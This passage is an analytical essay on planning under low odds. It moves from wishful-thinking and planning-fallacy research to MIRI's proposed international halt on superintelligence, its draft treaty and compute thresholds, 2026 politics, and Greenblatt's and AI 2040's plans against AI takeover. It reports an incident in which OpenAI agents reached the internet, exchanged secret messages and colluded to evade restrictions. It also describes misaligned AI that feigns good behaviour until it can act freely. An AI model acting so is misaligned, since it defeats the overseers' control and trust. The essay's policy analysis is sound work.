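The classic method uses a deck of cards. The experimenter tells participants what proportion of the cards are marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose them something. Participants then predict whether the next card will be marked. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, combined 12 samples of such predictions, from 841 people. The odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. At that ratio, if 50% of people predict a marked card when it would lose them money, 69% predict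 one when it would win them money.

The effect vanished when experimenters asked people how likely the card was. Across nine samples with 286 people, wanting an outcome made no measurable difference to how likely people judged it to be. Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, likewise found that people judged a colour no more likely to be drawn when it would win them money than when it would lose them money. Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, suggest that when people have to guess, they guess the outcome they want. In their own trivia experiments, desire hardly affected the answers unless both options seemed equally plausible.

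For events such as competitions and movements in share prices, Krizan and Windschitl's five samples showed a small effect on judged probability. Some of that effect may have another cause. In *Predicting World Cup results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) promised people money if a randomly chosen team won its next match, and those people rated the team's chances higher. People also rated a team's chances higher when the researchers drew their attention to it without offering money.

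Arnold's participants stated probabilities, and in the card games desire hardly changed the probabilities people stated. However, the card players knew how many cards were marked, while Arnold's participants were judging rules they had never seen in action. More recent experiments suggest that this difference matters. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested 1,714 people. In most of the experiments, participants said which way a striped pattern leaned. If it leaned one way, they had a one-in-three chance of getting an electric shock or losing money, whatever they answered. Over the first four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns but only 69.8% of the threatening ones, and the gap was wider when the pattern was hard to make out.

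Larger rewards for accuracy reduced the bias only in a task where people could take their time and count dots, and only among those who made the extra effort. In the fifth experiment, with 600 people, the bias appeared when people could lose money but not when they could win it, in which case they leaned towards pessimism. That may explain why earlier experiments, most of which offered prizes, had conflicting results. Engelmann and colleagues mention an unpublished 2011 study by Mayraz that found wishful thinking, and a 2022 replication attempt by Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez that found the opposite.

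Someone thinking about an AI catastrophe faces a threatened loss and ambiguous evidence, the conditions in which this bias appeared. Still, misreading stripes is very different from misjudging a research plan. There is also no reason to think that extinction would produce a much larger bias because it is so much worse. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10 pence to £5, people reported more anxiety, but the bias didn't grow significantly.

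### The planning fallacy

People also plan badly when the task is familiar and nothing frightening is at stake. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to people's tendency to expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. In the first experiment in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), 37 students predicted when they would hand in their theses. Those who finished had expected to need 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also gave a date that assumed everything would go as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then.

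Two further studies asked students how sure they were of finishing by the time they had predicted.

| Task | Average confidence | Finished in the predicted time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic work planned for the coming week | 74.1% | 37.1% |
| Other tasks planned for the coming week | 69.9% | 42.5% |
| School project, predicted while thinking aloud | 83.5% | 43.6% |

The students who thought aloud spent 71% of their remarks on how they would do the work and 3% on what might go wrong. They blamed temporary, one-off causes more for their own past delays than for their friends' delays. Arnold's participants similarly took each failure to mean only that one assumption was wrong, and moved on to the next.

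These results also suggest a more ordinary explanation of the puzzle exercise. Students were about 70% confident and much too optimistic, even though they had no sense that all was lost if they were wrong. Arnold's participants may also have been overconfident just because they were concentrating on their plan. Without a control group, he can't tell this apart from wishful thinking brought on by despair.

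In another of the experiments, 123 students had one or two weeks to finish a one-hour computer assignment. Of those who received no instructions about how to predict, 29.3% finished by the time they had predicted. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar work, and did little better, at 38.1%. A third group also described how they might come to finish this assignment at their usual time. Their average prediction was almost exactly right, and 60% finished by their predicted time. Their individual predictions were still off by about two days, as in the other groups, but were as likely to be too late as too early.

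Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring everything special about the current one, preferably by consulting an experienced outsider. This method can overcorrect. The students in the computer experiment typically finished about a day before a deadline, and Buehler and colleagues note that predictions based on this alone would have been far too pessimistic. Outside observers in their last study also overestimated how long other people would take. The method is also hard to apply to aligning a superintelligence, because there are no finished projects to ask about.

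### Keeping count of assumptions

Arnold had no firm prescription, but he was more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions, consider what they would do if those were wrong, and work out everything that has to go right for their research to pay off. A planner can do much of this on one sheet of paper. Suppose a plan needs three assumptions. The first has an 80% chance of being true, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third 50% if the first two are. The plan's chance is the product of these, 28%. If the planner had felt about 70% sure of it, either that feeling or one of the numbers is wrong. Bob's experience suggests adding a line for unforeseen problems. If the planner gives the plan a 60% chance of avoiding those, the total falls to 17%.

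The computer experiment suggests that, besides remembering past mistakes, the planner should write down how often their assumptions of this kind have turned out to be true, and then describe how this one could fail as the earlier ones did. This may only correct their estimates on average, but an error that is as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic is less dangerous to someone choosing between plans.

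For each assumption, the planner can record separately whether they are acting on it and how likely they think it is. A Baba Is You player who has found nothing better can sensibly try a plan that depends on an assumption they think is 10% likely, as long as they don't start calling it 70% likely. One person who later tried Arnold's exercise scrapped many plans, then solved two levels with the first plan they carried out. They said that seeing about 10% written next to a plan had pushed them to look for alternatives.

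The low probability may be discouraging to work under. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) optimistic about optimism*, found that people recommend more optimism to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making it. This advice may not work, but a planner can follow it safely by using the honest probability to choose a plan and then setting that probability aside during the work. Before starting, they should write down which result or date will make them look at it again.

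## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's bet on an international halt

MIRI has changed its mind several times about how humanity might survive. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong when he looked into the alignment problem, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment instead. It began its last big research push in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan, and in 2023 turned to government policy and public communication.

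The institute's new aim was for the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.

### Why MIRI changed outs

MIRI explained the decision in a strategy update in early 2024. It had long put more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty, because a treaty would obviously be hard to agree on and enforce. Then it became more pessimistic about research and less pessimistic about politics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of its staff had expected. In a poll of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years until AGI, and MIRI no longer thought that anyone was likely to solve alignment in time.

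Meanwhile, the public and politicians were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that MIRI's chief executive attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their p(doom).

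All of this was evidence of attention, but it didn't show that any government would make large sacrifices to reduce the risk, and MIRI didn't claim that it did. MIRI wrote, without giving a figure, that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

An organisation choosing between plans also needs to know how much its own work would change each plan's chances. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented on roughly these grounds. Thiergart agreed that campaigning could help in the short term, but thought MIRI had more to offer through research, especially research that regulators could use to set safety standards. Thiergart also expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

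The two plans depend on each other, because MIRI wants a halt partly to give researchers time. Suppose alignment research has a 1% chance of succeeding at the current pace of AI development and a 30% chance if a halt gives it several decades. Each percentage point that campaigning adds to the chance of a halt then adds 0.29 points to the chance of survival. If a halt is only 2% likely, research that doubled the 1% to 2% would add 0.98 points, as much as campaigning that made a halt about 3.4 points more likely. MIRI's choice makes sense if its researchers couldn't achieve anything like that doubling in the time left, which is what MIRI believes. (Yudkowsky and Soares would rather spend the time on making people more intelligent and leave alignment to them.)

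In case governments weren't ready to halt AI development, MIRI also wanted them to build an "off switch", the laws and technical controls that would let them later shut down a dangerous project or the whole field. In its communications strategy, however, MIRI refused to tone down its demand for a halt. It feared that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise. It thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

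### Why a halt would have to be global

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that if the leading AI companies stopped, another would destroy the world about a year later. He can hold that view and still support a halt, because the minimum he called for in *TIME* was much stronger than a few companies stopping voluntarily. It was an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with an international agreement to enforce it.

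In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty with its own estimate of how much time a pause would gain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the US and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. They don't know how long any of these developers would then need to get from today's best systems to superintelligence.

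To avoid Yudkowsky's objection, a halt therefore has to stop everyone who could build a superintelligence, including countries that refuse to join, and keep working as that group grows. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do work that takes about 3,900 today. A treaty that controlled only large data centres would gradually stop working, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A halt meant to last decades therefore has to restrict research as well as chips.

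### Four possible futures

The same team had compared a halt with the alternatives in a May 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. It described four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rated the danger of each.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
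| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the national project, the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. Light-touch regulation is close to the present situation. Under the threat of sabotage, countries hold back because rivals would wreck any project that got too far ahead. This is stable only while countries can see and damage one another's projects. The team considers only the halt acceptable.

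These ratings are the team's judgements of how dangerous each future would be if it came about. They leave out how likely each future is, and a halt's main weakness is its low likelihood. The agenda lists "difficult to implement" among a halt's drawbacks, along with slower benefits from AI and the fact that a halt is not a complete strategy, since people must still do something with the time.

The off switch is easier to defend than the halt, because a government that doubts the whole argument about alignment might still want to be able to stop a project that terrorists could exploit or that risked starting a war. An off switch would also be useful after many different surprises, which makes it the kind of general preparation Yudkowsky recommended in 2022.

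### The draft agreement

In its November 2025 draft, the team tries to specify exactly what a halt would involve. Signatories would be prohibited from developing or deploying a superintelligence, and from allowing anyone under their jurisdiction to work towards one. The US and China would lead, forming an executive council that decides unanimously, with a technical body under it for monitoring. Other countries would join later.

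The main limits apply to training, and the unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives three thresholds:

| Computation used | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | No further training of an already trained model |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No training at all |

These limits are low. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training a new model on that scale would be illegal. People could keep using existing models and get permission for some specialised training, for example in medicine.

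Inspectors would check compliance mostly by watching chips, which are easier to find than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from a single supplier, ASML. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach the first threshold, five months to reach the second and four years to reach the third. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore carry out a run that should have been monitored, but would struggle to complete the largest forbidden ones.

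Research is harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work they want to ban. They propose using interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies to monitor them. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest secret research. Any member could request an inspection at short notice.

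Members could respond to a suspected project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with limited cyberattacks or military strikes. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build a superintelligence.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. In the staged version, the US and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking its own chips. They then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify compliance. Only then do they sign a treaty and bring in other countries.

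Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. The team argues that the present course poses a greater risk of abuse, because a private company might build an aligned superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it.

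### What happened in 2026

When people say that governments lack the political will to make sacrifices to reduce the risk, MIRI replies that the will to adopt a policy is often missing until it suddenly appears. It expects that an alarming near miss, a surge of public support or a better understanding among politicians could bring rapid change. There was some of each in 2026.

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. More signed later, and IFP, an American think tank, puts the total above 1,300. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the speed of AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they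 did ask for something like MIRI's off switch. The letter is good evidence that many people who understand the technology want such a switch, but not that they would support using it or approve of a treaty as strict as MIRI's.

The US government had also shown that it could restrain American AI companies quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model after officials judged its abilities too similar to those of Anthropic's models. In both cases officials restricted access to finished models, whereas a halt has to prevent dangerous models from being trained.

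On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cites an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. It says OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. The incident resembles the near miss MIRI had in mind.

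The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill also commits the US to seeking international agreements. Without them, the ban and pause would run into the six-month problem. In their summary of the bill, its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, define superintelligence by its abilities, and include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. MIRI's limits on computation are cruder, but a developer can check them before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict the finished model's abilities.

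Two members of Congress have sponsored a bill close to what MIRI wanted, which it could hardly have expected in 2020. But two sponsors are far short of a majority, and the bill hasn't become law.

Casar's party, the Democrats, won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and takes control in January 2027. It will then decide which bills come to a vote, so the ban has a better chance of a hearing. But the ban may still lack a majority in one or both houses. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, or Congress would need enough votes to override his veto.

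Trump's view matters even more for a treaty. He met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, and *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents but made no major breakthroughs. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep it under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence". The White House had adopted that term as its name for AI in general, so the remark is less significant than it sounds. Trump opposed global regulation that might stifle the technology, and China's account of the meeting contained no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China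 Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work.

The channel and the military understanding resemble the early steps in MIRI's staged plan, and a government that wanted to go further could build on them. IFP has recommended that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. But neither the channel nor the understanding limits training or gives anyone access to a data centre, and two countries that intended to keep racing would also want a way to handle accidents. There is also little trust between the two governments. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes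 how new American curbs on AI chips were already straining relations after Shenzhen. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the race.

On this evidence, governments were more likely to build part of an off switch than they had been in 2023. The evidence for a halt is much weaker, and Trump's statements in Shenzhen count against one.

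### Enforcement and secret projects

Even a signed treaty might fail. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. They name two threats: countries outside the agreement and secret projects run by member states. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might decide that abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves was the lesser risk.

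The longer a halt has to last, the more reliable it must be. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone defeats it, it has a 90% chance of lasting five years but only a 55% chance of lasting thirty. Cutting the annual risk to 0.5% would raise the chance of lasting thirty years to 86%. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, and they want an agreement that could last for decades.

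They also chose to keep existing chips, so a country that openly broke the agreement might be able to build a superintelligence before anyone could intervene. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could increase the time that country would need to a decade or more. The team rejected this because it would cost more and end the safe use of current models.

Military enforcement is the most alarming part of the plan, because the draft allows strikes on data centres, and a strike on a nuclear power's territory could start a war. The 2025 agenda nonetheless rates the risk of war under a halt as low. MIRI replies that countries which see a rival's superintelligence as a mortal threat may attack with or without a treaty. The draft gives countries other measures to try first and requires them to justify any use of force. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive alliance, and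 points out that former enemies have formed such alliances against an urgent common threat. The comparison depends on the US and China both seeing the threat as urgent. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither was worried enough in mid-2025, and the meetings in 2026 don't show that this has changed.

### Lost benefits and disputed danger

For people who expect AI to go well, the main drawback of a halt is losing the good that AI would have done. A reader of MIRI's communications strategy put the chance of catastrophe this century below 20% and took MIRI's estimate to be above 80%. The reader expected AI to be very good for people alive today and thought it premature to shut down a field because of informal arguments that had produced few testable predictions.

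Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments strictly regulate industries such as nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. That is a strong reason to sacrifice a lot for safety, but it doesn't show that this agreement would provide it, and a person who puts the danger at 10% has more to lose from a badly run halt than one who puts it at 90%. MIRI accepts that never building a superintelligence would be a tragedy, and the draft agreement would still allow self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and other narrow uses.

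Another reader complained that Yudkowsky used to expect a small group to write the code for a self-improving AI, and that he played down the importance of computing power. If that description is fair, a halt is an out partly because he was wrong. Counting chips could not have stopped small groups from writing such a program, but AI turned out to need thousands of specialised chips from a few factories. This is a good example of what Yudkowsky called a positive model violation.

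### Is a halt a comfortable improbability?

A critic could apply Yudkowsky's own warning to MIRI. MIRI lost hope in alignment research, saw no other way for humanity to survive, and settled on an international halt, which almost everyone considers politically impossible. Arnold's puzzle players did something similar when they decided that an assumption was probably true because they couldn't solve the level without it.

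Unlike those players, MIRI kept calling its plan very unlikely to succeed after choosing it. Effort can also change MIRI's odds, since campaigners may be able to persuade politicians. Partial success would still be useful, because the off switch could help governments even if they never agree to a full halt.

The charge has more force against MIRI's expectation, stated by Scher and colleagues, that the political will for a halt would exist once leaders understood the danger. The heads of AI companies have talked publicly about the danger for years and kept building. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described a growing view among developers that they might need to slow down but that no company could do so alone. Governments could be in the same position, so understanding the danger is not enough. Each side also has to believe that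 the other will stop. The draft's inspections are meant to provide that assurance, but the two governments would have to trust the inspections before seeing them work.

The plan also needs several things to go right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the US comes to want a halt, a 50% chance that China joins if it does, a 50% chance that the agreement then holds for long enough, and a 50% chance that people use the time successfully. The plan would then have a 2.5% chance of success. China's chance of joining may be higher than 50%, because an incident that frightened the US government would probably frighten the Chinese government too. If China were certain to join, the plan's chance of success would be 5%. Both figures fit MIRI's "very unlikely", and either could still justify the work if the alternatives were worse.

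If governments never agree to a halt, the most direct loss is the research MIRI's staff could have done instead. A partial halt could do more harm, because it might stop the most cautious developers and leave less cautious ones in the lead.

Three developments would show that the out is closing. One is the spread of chips to places that inspectors can't find, including secret government data centres, which Scher and colleagues thought probably didn't exist on a large scale in 2025. Another is a method for building powerful AI with little computation. The third is an AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Once such an AI exists, limits on training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to control its use. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were especially worried about AI automating AI research, so the political support that MIRI had been waiting for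 may be growing partly because time is running out for its treaty to work.

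## AI 2040 and the plans for different levels of political will

MIRI campaigns for an international halt because it thinks nothing weaker would be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what people should do at every level of political will, including very low ones. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations that differ in how much governments and AI companies will sacrifice to prevent a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people.

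| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they do | Time gained for safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | Invest heavily in safety and let AI improve slowly | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | Secures a lead and spends it on a focused safety effort | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | Spends its lead over rivals on alignment, then hands the work to AI systems | 2–9 months |
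| D | A small team inside a company | Uses a limited share of the company's computing power to reduce the worst risks | Whatever the race allows |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing | None |

Under Plans C and D, people don't have time to solve alignment themselves, so they try to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the research. Greenblatt expects this to be rough even under Plan C. Under Plan E, hardly anyone is available to do safety work, so he thinks the priority is to increase political will.

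Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Plan D is close to the present situation, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safeguards in place, while Plan E has nobody doing this. By his figures, moving from Plan E to Plan D lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, nearly as much as the 38 points gained by moving from Plan D to Plan A's enforced international agreement. The ten people probably don't account for the whole 30 points, since a company that employs them is likely to be more careful in other ways too. By July 2026 Greenblatt had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, because 7% would require a nearly ideal version of it.

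### Where the danger is and where work helps

That July, Greenblatt and five co-authors published *AI 2040*, a long policy scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for the forecast *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* labels its plans with Greenblatt's letters but defines them somewhat differently. In its Plan B, the US sabotages China's AI programme to widen the American lead. The scenario also adds a Plan C+, in which the US gains time through domestic regulation and measures such as export controls.

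*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the odds that five AI 2040 authors gave each plan and the takeover risk that one of them, Eli Lifland, estimated for each. The last column below multiplies the midpoint of each range of odds by Lifland's risk estimate.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Takeover risk if it does | Contribution to overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 28% | 2.5 points |
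| B: sabotage | 8–15% | 50% | 5.8 points |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 55% | 9.1 points |
| C: company spends its lead | 10–20% | 60% | 9.0 points |
| D: race | 25–50% | 75% | 28.1 points |

Just over half of the 54.5 points come from Plan D, and 85% come from C, C+ and D together. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, and he is much more pessimistic than Greenblatt about Plan D. Even with Greenblatt's risk estimates of 45% and 19%, Plan D contributes ten times as much risk as Plan A.

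Greenblatt says most effort should go into Plans C and D. The table alone doesn't justify that, because it shows where catastrophes would happen but not which ones people could prevent. Greenblatt also has to judge that work done now can noticeably lower the risk under C and D.

There is a reasonable case for that judgement. Under Plan A, thousands of researchers would have ten years to work, so they would probably find a given safeguard even if nobody invented it today. A small team in the middle of a race can use only what is ready and needs few resources. At the midpoint odds, a project that lowered the risk under Plan D by two points would lower the overall risk by 0.75 points. A project aimed at Plan A would have to lower the risk there by more than eight points to match it.

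The judgement fails if companies ignore the safeguards. Buck Shlegeris, a colleague of Greenblatt's, has said that researchers now know of about 40 fairly easy measures that would probably remove much of the problem, but that he has become far more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies have the time or willingness to adopt. If he is right, finding another measure would help little, and the employees and executives who decide what a company does have the influence. Greenblatt also stresses their role.

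Campaigners can also change which plan happens, because political will depends partly on what people do. The gain formula doesn't include this effect, since it holds the probability of each world fixed. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.47 points with Lifland's figures and by 0.26 points with Greenblatt's newer ones. Someone choosing between safety research and campaigning therefore has to judge whether it is easier to make a race two points safer or to make an international agreement two or three points more likely.

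### A deal that neither side has to trust

*AI 2040* is mainly about Plan A, which it recommends rather than predicts, though it calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for". In this scenario, a deal between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The American president proposes the deal in 2029. China's leaders accept because they fear job losses, unrest, uncontrollable AI and what the US might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Chipmakers and the owners of large data centres then publish their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. Companies stop all new training but can keep running the models they have. Engineers fit the data centres with devices that would reveal a new training run.

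Declarations start with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. Within a year, they cover every company with more than about 2,800. About 1% of computing power can't be traced through the records. Satellite images later reveal half of that, and both governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who reports the rest. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says inspectors could track 98.5% of existing chips.

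Most other countries join, and training resumes in 2030 under new rules. Developers must publish nearly all their research, though they keep the finished models and customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries can then catch up, which prevents a few firms from controlling all the most powerful systems. Regulators slow progress whenever they need more time to be confident about safety. They also steer it towards bigger computers and away from better algorithms, because a government can switch off or destroy a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

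AI reaches the level of the best human experts in 2035, and the members pause there. Even with this slowdown, change would feel very fast, and the American economy would grow by about 50% in 2032 alone.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, discusses the risk that if the deal collapsed, countries would go back to racing with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped. The proposed solution is for each power to put its new data centres where the other could easily seize or destroy them. China's would go in Canada and America's in Mongolia. A country that broke the deal would lose its new computers, and the race would restart from roughly where it had stopped.

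If that threat failed, Plan A could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader pointed out that dozens of companies, not just one or two, would then be close to superintelligence.

The same reader asked why a secret Chinese project in the scenario would take more than ten years to do what an open race would do in about one. One author replied that the project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has around 200 million and uses half of them for AI research, so it would start with 1/200 of that research capacity. It could still read everyone else's published algorithms. This is one reason the authors want progress to come from bigger computers, which a secret project can't copy.

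Kokotajlo expects the first verification equipment to cost less than $10 billion and thinks it might add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. Those costs are small for an industry of this size. Detecting forbidden research is harder than counting chips. Another reader complained that the plan gives precise confidence levels for the chip count but none for how much research a cheat could hide in permitted computer traffic.

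### What ten years would be for

The extra time is mostly for alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short, partly because developers can't simply fix each problem as it appears. The worst failures may be invisible, since a capable, misaligned AI might understand its situation and behave well until it no longer had to. He also expects several changes in how AI works on the way to superintelligence, each of which could force developers to stop, reconsider and perhaps repeat some training. Safe designs may also take longer to train.

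He doubts that even ten years would be enough for human researchers alone. Plan A relies on building AI systems that match human researchers, confirming they are trustworthy, and then having enormous numbers of them work on alignment at perhaps 100 times human speed. Until then, people would have to keep systems they don't fully trust under control. One author says that if these controls stopped working before AI reached the level of top experts, the pause would have to come earlier. The pause could also last indefinitely if nobody solved alignment.

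Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but he thinks every alternative is worse. Given how likely he thinks Plan A is to happen, he expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

The deal may also come too late. Negotiations in the scenario begin in 2029, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI to automate all AI research was the end of 2028. By his estimate, there was about an even chance that this automation, which the deal is meant to slow down, would happen before negotiations began. If it did, this version of the out would probably no longer be available, because a few companies could reach superintelligence before inspectors had finished counting chips.

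### Plan S and Plan A*

Under Plan S, governments stop progress in the most advanced AI for at least several years, and some supporters want more than 25 years. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a detailed agreement of this kind. The AI Futures Project says Plan S might even be better than Plan A. Its main objection is that the agreement would probably break down eventually and the race would start again.

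A reader proposed slowing that restart. The US, China and their allies would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories, and would disperse the teams who know how to build them. If the agreement then collapsed, the reader expected countries to need 10 to 20 years to recover, giving them time to negotiate another. The reader argued that destroying the industry might not be much harder politically than Plan A, since Plan A would also cause a stock market crash.

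One author thought this could be at least as good as Plan A, but worried about secret projects. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world that had given up computers, though it would be almost irrelevant in Plan A's world, which is full of them. The reader replied that chips tend to fail after about five years, that spies would probably find the cluster, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would be willing to bomb it.

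They also disagreed about how useful the time would be. Another reply to the proposal was that a pause helps much less without advanced AI to do useful work during it. The reader expected a long pause to help anyway, because the world tends to improve, and hoped that a century from now the US and China might get along as well as France and Germany do today. People will prefer Plan A if they think alignment needs help from powerful AI, and Plan S if they think that help is too dangerous to rely on.

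A third option, which another participant called "Plan A*", keeps much of Plan A but has governments severely limit the supply of computing power rather than restrict research on algorithms. Governments would let that research continue, expecting a shortage of chips to slow it. The participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

That estimate depends on how much researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Suppose superintelligence requires a 1,000-fold increase in effective computing power, meaning the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If hardware grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the increase takes less than three years. Freezing the amount of hardware extends that to just over six years. If the shortage of chips also cuts the efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, it takes 17 years. One reader of *AI 2040*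 claimed that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on computing power, which would support the longest of these estimates.

### The critic who played to outs

A reader applied this report's rule most directly, saying that humanity's best course was to prepare for unlikely futures in which it gets lucky, "i.e., playing to our outs". The reader thought a sudden surge of political will was one of the most likely forms of luck, and that people would then need a plan that could save them. Plan A would fail, in the reader's view, because researchers could keep looking for better learning algorithms. Someone would probably eventually publish one efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, making controls on giant data centres useless.

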